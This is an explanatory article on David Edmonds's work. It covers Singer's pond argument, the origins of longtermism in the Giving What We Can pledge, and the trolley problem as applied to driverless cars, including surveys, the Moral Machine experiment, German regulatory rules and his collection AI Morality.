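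A more modest objection is that the pond differs from world poverty in ways that matter. Gill (2026), in *Book review*, lists differences in context, scale and how easily the problem can be fixed. At the pond there is one child and you can see whether you have saved her, whereas a donor relies on organisations far away and there are always more people to help. The economist Angus Deaton argues that foreign aid can do harm by making governments less dependent on their own citizens, a criticism that came up when Edmonds talked to Harris (2025) in *The Philosophy of Good and Evil*. These objections challenge the claim that giving works, not Singer's principle.

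Another objection is political, that charity is a sticking plaster that leaves corruption and unequal power as they were. In The New Republic's *What Happened to Effective Altruism?*, Edmonds says the best reply is that Singer's followers have no special attachment to charities. If lobbying politicians would do more good, they should pay for that. In *Death in a Shallow Pond by David Edmonds*, Neri accuses Edmonds of ignoring capitalism and defending Singer like a "true believer", and asks which charity the opponents of slavery should have given to. Abolitionists did raise money for their campaigns, so Edmonds's reply can cover them. But the benefits of political change are much harder to measure than those of a vaccine, and people who insist on measurement may overlook them.

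Edmonds answers several of these objections on Singer's behalf, but this doesn't mean he accepts Singer's conclusion. *No simple answers*, a review, reports that Edmonds closes with the thought that almost none of us will give as much as the pond example requires. That leaves open how much a decent person has to give. When the Blog of the APA interviewed him, Edmonds raised the question of whether Singer was right but didn't answer it.

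### How future people got into the pledge

Singer's essay helped to inspire effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good for others. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income. At first the money was meant for people in poverty.

Edmonds told Yeoh that they asked Parfit to sign, and that he approved of the movement but quibbled about the wording. Parfit wanted a promise rather than a pledge, for reasons Edmonds never worked out. He disliked "give" because it implied that people in rich countries had a right to their money, when they had just been lucky. He also objected to "what we can", because most of them could manage far more than 10 per cent. More importantly, he wanted members to be free to spend the money on people who were not yet born.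 After some negotiation, the pledge changed.

Edmonds thinks this was the beginning of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority of our time. Once the pledge allowed for future people, he says, members could take up causes such as preventing pandemics and reducing the risks of AI.

Lofthouse says that Parfit supported the movement and criticised parts of it, but he was reviewing Edmonds's biography, so this is not independent evidence. The story of the pledge may well be right, but it leaves out much of where longtermism came from. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that reducing the risk of human extinction should come before almost everything else, and in 2005 he founded an Oxford institute to study such risks. Parfit had made a similar case about extinction in his 1984 book. The new wording probably made it easier for an existing idea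 to spread among people who had joined to fight poverty.

Edmonds told The New Republic that the movement's turn to the far future attracted people from Silicon Valley who may have cared less about the very poor. MacAskill had encouraged Sam Bankman-Fried to go into business and give away his earnings. Bankman-Fried became one of the movement's richest donors, but he turned out to be a fraudster. Asked whether such scandals were a bug or a feature, Edmonds said a bit of both. He thinks the movement has learned not to depend so heavily on a few wealthy people.

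### The next book

Edmonds also wrote a book about the trolley problem, and he regards *Death in a Shallow Pond* as its sister book. He thinks inventing a good thought experiment takes literary skill as much as philosophical skill. Thomson's argument would still work if her patient were a bricklayer, but readers remember the Society of Music Lovers, who kidnap a stranger to save their violinist. Singer didn't need the pond to make his point either, but Edmonds suspects that hardly anyone would remember the paper without it.

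In August 2026 Edmonds was planning a history of philosophy from the twentieth century onwards, told through famous thought experiments and the lives of the people who invented them. It will cover the philosophy of mind, language, science and art as well as ethics. He is content with 350 good words a day, and reckons a substantial book takes a year and a half to two years at that rate.

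## How did he come to write about machine ethics, and what does he argue?

Machine ethics is the question of what moral rules autonomous machines should follow, and who should choose those rules and answer for them. Edmonds came to the subject through *Would You Kill the Fat Man?* (2013), his book about the choices people face in thought experiments involving runaway trains. It examines why most people think you may cause one death to save five people in some circumstances but not in others. A few years later, when companies were testing driverless cars, it looked as if engineers might have to settle the same puzzle in advance.

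### The switch and the footbridge

A runaway train is heading for five people tied to the track. You are standing next to a lever that would send it down a side-track, where it would kill one man. Most people say you should pull the lever. In a second case, you are on a footbridge next to a very large man. If you push him off, his body will stop the train and he will die. This would also kill one person to save five, but almost everyone says you shouldn't push him.

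Philippa Foot published the original version of the lever case in a 1967 paper about abortion. Judith Jarvis Thomson added the footbridge case in 1976.

A utilitarian sees no difference between the two cases, because five lives outweigh one in both, and considers our reluctance to push the man a mistake. A Kantian holds that a person must never be used merely as a means to benefit someone else. Pushing the man uses him as a buffer, whereas nobody uses the man on the side-track.

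Edmonds told Yeoh that he thinks intention explains the difference. If you pull the lever, you know the man on the side-track will die, but his death doesn't help you save the five. If he wriggled free, your plan would still work and you would be delighted. On the footbridge, you need the train to hit the man. If he fell clear of the track, the five would die, so you can't call his death a side effect.

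Thomson later challenged this explanation by imagining a side-track that loops back to the main line. If the one man's body didn't stop the train, it would come round and hit the five from the other direction. Pulling the lever saves the five only because the train hits him, as on the footbridge, yet many people still think you may pull it. Anyone who relies on intention has to say that these people are wrong, or that someone who pulls the lever doesn't intend the train to hit the man.

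### From trains to cars

By about 2016 Edmonds was applying the trolley problem to machines. In *Ethics of Machines*, a short talk for the website Serious Science, he pointed out that we know whom to hold responsible if a drunk driver injures someone, but that if a driverless car does, we might blame the owner, the manufacturer, the insurance company or whoever wrote the software.

He went much further in *Can we teach robots ethics?*, the article that accompanied his BBC programme of October 2017. It opens with a scenario set in 2027. Two children wrestling on a grassy bank roll into the road in front of a driverless car. The car has no time to brake, and if it swerved left it would hit an oncoming motorbike. Edmonds asks whether the government, the manufacturer or the buyer should decide what the car does. A buyer might choose a car's ethics in the showroom along with its colour.

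Much of the article reports other people's views. Ron Arkin, who works on the ethics of autonomous weapons, wants to program them with something like the Geneva Conventions, because he thinks they could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Edmonds describes this as horrendously complex, since a robot would have to tell an enemy holding a knife from a surgeon holding one. Susan Anderson, a philosopher, and her husband Michael, a computer scientist, would rather give a machine a few principles, such as avoiding suffering, and let it learn from examples how to apply them. If a patient refused medicine, for instance, a care robot might respect that for a few hours but call for help once the patient's life was in danger.

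Edmonds worries that machines that learn may pick up human prejudices, such as the idea that a John is more likely than a Joanna to make a good scientist. He also worries that they may become so hard to predict that nobody understands their decisions. As a partial solution, he suggests insisting on being able to audit the code when something goes wrong. But if a system learned its behaviour from examples, the code may reveal very little about why it acted as it did. Edmonds also thinks punishing a robot is pointless, so some person or company has to take the blame.

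On the other side, he points out that a driverless car never gets drunk or tired, and that car accidents kill more than a million people a year. He is less sure that consistency is always good. The legal philosopher John Tasioulas told him that something important would be lost if machines sentenced criminals, even if they did it consistently.

Amy Rimmer, the lead engineer on Jaguar Land Rover's autonomous car, questioned whether the trolley problem should delay driverless cars, since she hadn't needed to solve it to pass her driving test. Edmonds called this an excellent question. If driverless cars save lives overall, he asked, why not allow them on the road before deciding what they should do in very rare situations?

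### One rule for every car

In November 2018 Edmonds proposed an answer to the rare situations in *The Guardian*. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Driverless cars will hardly ever face a real trolley dilemma.
2. When they do, people will accept utilitarian choices from a machine that they would reject from a human being.
3. The government should therefore impose a single rule on all cars, which is to minimise loss of life.
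4. Cars should follow the rule even if it means sacrificing their own passengers.

The prediction about what people will accept can't justify the rule, because people sometimes accept bad rules and reject good ones. The best justification is probably that the rule lowers everyone's risk, given that no one knows in advance who will be in which accident.

Suppose, to take an invented example, that over ten years 100 driverless cars, each with one passenger, have to choose between killing the passenger and killing three pedestrians. If they all protect their passengers, 300 people die. Under Edmonds's rule, 100 die. If you knew you would be one of these 400 people but not which one, your chance of dying would be three in four if the cars protected passengers and one in four under Edmonds's rule. Even a selfish person should then prefer his rule. The argument is less persuasive to someone who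 goes everywhere by car and expects always to be the passenger.

Most accidents of this kind are more like the lever case than the footbridge case. If a car swerves towards one pedestrian to avoid five, the five are saved even if he jumps clear. Foot's original case is even closer to these accidents, because the driver of a runaway tram makes the choice, whereas Edmonds usually tells it with a bystander. A bystander who does nothing lets five people die, but a driver who does nothing runs them over. Like the driver, a car with failed brakes will hit somebody whatever it does. So people could accept the utilitarian choice from a car without holding machines and humans to different standards. A proper test of Edmonds's prediction would be a footbridge case, such as a car that could stop a runaway lorry only by pushing a cyclist into its path.

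### Would anyone buy one?

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys that asked Americans about cars like the ones Edmonds wants. In one survey, 76 per cent of 182 people said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, average approval of the sacrifice was 23 per cent when it would save only one pedestrian.

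People wanted others to have self-sacrificing cars but were much less keen to ride in one themselves. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that would protect them.

Governments often solve this sort of problem by making everyone follow the same rule, as Edmonds suggests. But Bonnefon and colleagues found that most people didn't want that either. In their last survey, 393 respondents put their likelihood of buying a driverless car at 59 out of 100 if the government didn't regulate the car's choices and 21 if it did.

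Another of the surveys compared human drivers with machines, which bears directly on Edmonds's prediction. People thought self-sacrifice was about equally moral for both. They were more willing to have the law require it of machines, which gives Edmonds some support. But even for machines, their average willingness was below the midpoint of the scale.

The reluctance to buy could matter more than the dilemmas. In the invented example, Edmonds's rule saves 200 lives over ten years. Suppose that driverless cars would also save 1,600 lives a year by driving better than people do. If the rule put off enough buyers to delay the cars by more than six and a half weeks, the delay would lead to more deaths than the rule prevented. A compulsory rule stops people from buying a driverless car that gives more priority to its passengers, but they can still drive themselves.

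These surveys date from 2015, when hardly anyone had been in a driverless car, and the respondents, who received 25 cents each, had to imagine buying one. Bonnefon and his co-authors warned that opinion might change. It is also unclear how much the finding applies to driverless taxis, since a passenger who is late for work may not ask how the car would behave in a crash.

### Forty million decisions

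The study Edmonds cites in *The Guardian* is probably *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), which came out the month before. It describes an online game in which a driverless car's brakes fail and players choose who dies. In one scenario, the car can stay on course and kill three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside. Each session had 13 accidents. Across the game, the researchers varied nine things, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally.

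More than two million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions. Their strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. All else being equal, players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one.

This is good evidence that many people like the idea of saving the greater number. It doesn't show that they would accept choices from a machine that they would reject from a person, because the game's questions were only about cars. The players also chose to take part, so they weren't a representative sample of any country.

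The result about age is a problem for anyone who wants to base the rule on public opinion. A rule that only counts lives would have a car kill one child to save two pensioners, which many players might not like. Edmonds can reply that the public is right about numbers and wrong about age, but then he needs a moral argument for which preferences count. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) describes how researchers might mistake what most people prefer for the right answer and then judge a car's software against it. Edmond Awad, one of the experiment's authors, had said its original purpose was purely descriptive.

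The preference for saving more people also varies from country to country. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), which adapts the dilemmas to robots, lists scores on a scale from 0 (the weakest preference among 117 countries) to 1 (the strongest). The United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0. Japan's score means that the number of deaths affected players' choices less there than anywhere else on the list, not that players didn't care how many people died. Edmonds's rule might therefore be easier to introduce in some countries than in others.

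### The German rules

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, led by a former constitutional court judge, had already proposed twenty rules for these situations in 2017. Under these, cars must put human life before animals and property. They must not distinguish between people by age, sex or physical condition, so they could not follow the players' preference for children.

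The commission's position on numbers is harder to follow. It forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, but says that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It reasons that nobody knows who the victims will be when engineers write the software, so if the programming lowers the risk for every road user equally, it was in the interests even of those who later die. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which may harm a few people but lowers everyone's risk beforehand. The argument for Edmonds's rule in the invented example is much the same. But the commission refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several, and admitted that its members hadn't reached full agreement.

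It disagrees with Edmonds about passengers. It argues that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others, even if there is no other way to save them, so the law can't impose that duty on people because they are in a car. It also argues that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't. A car therefore wouldn't be allowed to swerve onto the pavement and kill a bystander to save its five passengers, although a rule that only counted deaths would require it to.

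The philosopher John Harris made a similar objection to the Moral Machine in a 2019 talk on Oxford Podcasts. He argued that no driver, human or machine, is entitled to impose death on innocent road users, so there is no point in surveying people about which ones to choose. This argument works well for a bystander on the pavement, but it is less help when the brakes have failed and everyone in front of the car is equally innocent, because the car will kill someone anyway.

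### Are trolley cases any use on the road?

Other critics object to the thought experiments themselves. The philosopher Mary Midgley complained that trolley cases were artificial examples that let philosophers avoid looking at real issues. Edmonds answered this kind of criticism in 2023, when Yeoh told him that the economist Diane Coyle disliked thought experiments. He said that because the real world is so messy, it helps to remove some of the complications and see what is left. But he thinks some trolley cases are useless. He doubts, for example, that anyone has a strong sense of what to do if the only way to save five people is to push a tractor that pushes a man in front of a train.

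His defence works better for the original puzzle than for cars. On the footbridge, we know for certain that the man will die and the five will live, so we can concentrate on whether it is wrong to push him. A car's software has to work with probabilities, and a thought experiment without them omits much of what the software has to decide. Bonnefon and his co-authors, who left uncertainty out of their surveys, gave the example of a car that could avoid a motorcyclist by swerving into a wall. The passenger would be more likely to survive that crash than the motorcyclist would be to survive being hit. Minimising loss of life would therefore mean swerving, which would shift the risk from the motorcyclist to the passenger.

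Similar choices come up in ordinary driving. A car that leaves more room for a cyclist may have to move closer to the traffic on its other side. On any one journey this will almost certainly hurt nobody, but over millions or billions of journeys it affects whether more cyclists or more passengers die. The Moral Machine researchers told Inside Science that they call this the "statistical trolley problem". If they are right, it hardly matters that dramatic dilemmas are rare, and Edmonds's rule would mainly affect how much space cars leave and how fast they go.

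In 2017 Edmonds wrote that driverless cars still faced many technical problems, but that a moral obstacle might also delay them. The cars have since come into use without agreement on how to solve the trolley problem, much as Rimmer had argued. By late 2025 the American company Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week, and according to its own analyses, its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

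Driverless cars have run into trouble for other reasons. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of another company, Cruise, after an accident in San Francisco. A human driver had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. The car had failed to detect where she was and was not choosing between lives. The state still had to decide whom to hold to account, a question Edmonds had raised in his Serious Science talk, and it acted against the company.

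### A novel and two collections

After the *Guardian* article, Edmonds's work on machines was mostly writing for children and editing other philosophers. In *Undercover Robot* (2020), a children's novel he wrote with Bertie Fraser, an android has to pass as a human schoolgirl.

*Future Morality* (2021) is a collection of essays by 29 philosophers. AI is only one of its subjects, which also include artificial wombs, cryonics and drugs that might improve people's relationships. Some essays are about whether software can predict crime and whether robots can be responsible for what they do.

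*AI Morality*, which Oxford University Press published in August 2024, is entirely about AI. According to Gill, a theologian who reviewed it for the *Church Times*, Edmonds raises concerns in his introduction that AI may erode people's autonomy, rely on biased algorithms and eliminate jobs. There may also be nobody to hold accountable for errors, because people dismiss them as blips or insist that the machine is always right. The example is the Horizon scandal, in which the British Post Office trusted faulty accounting software and prosecuted hundreds of innocent sub-postmasters. Horizon was ordinary software, so the example is about people's willingness to believe a computer, which could become a bigger problem with systems that are harder to check.

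Other people wrote the chapters, and the conclusions are theirs. Linda Eggert writes about autonomous weapons and human rights. The Oxford Uehiro Centre lists four chapters by its researchers. Jonathan Pugh covers insurance, and Gabriel De Marco and Tom Douglas ask whether AI allows online advertisers to control people. César Palacios-González considers Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and Binesh Hass writes about AI and discriminatory intent, a subject close to that of Edmonds's doctorate.

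In the last essay, Ruth Chang argues that people should use AI for advice but make the final decision themselves when the decision seriously affects someone vulnerable. That would be impossible in Edmonds's car, which has a fraction of a second to act. Under his 2018 proposal, people would make the decision years earlier, when the government writes the rule.

Gill called the collection "distinguished, well-priced, and timely", although he regretted that Edmonds hadn't included a theologian. He noticed that the essays typically begin with AI's benefits in some area and then detail its drawbacks, and that none of the contributors thinks AI can be reversed.

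Edmonds has said very little about AI in public in 2025 and 2026, and he doesn't seem to have taken a position on whether it could cause a catastrophe. The closest he has come is an answer he gave in 2023, when Yeoh asked whether he would take a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. Edmonds said he definitely wouldn't, because extinction would be so terrible that he would need better odds. He wasn't talking about AI, but his answer gives a reason to be very careful with any technology that might wipe people out.
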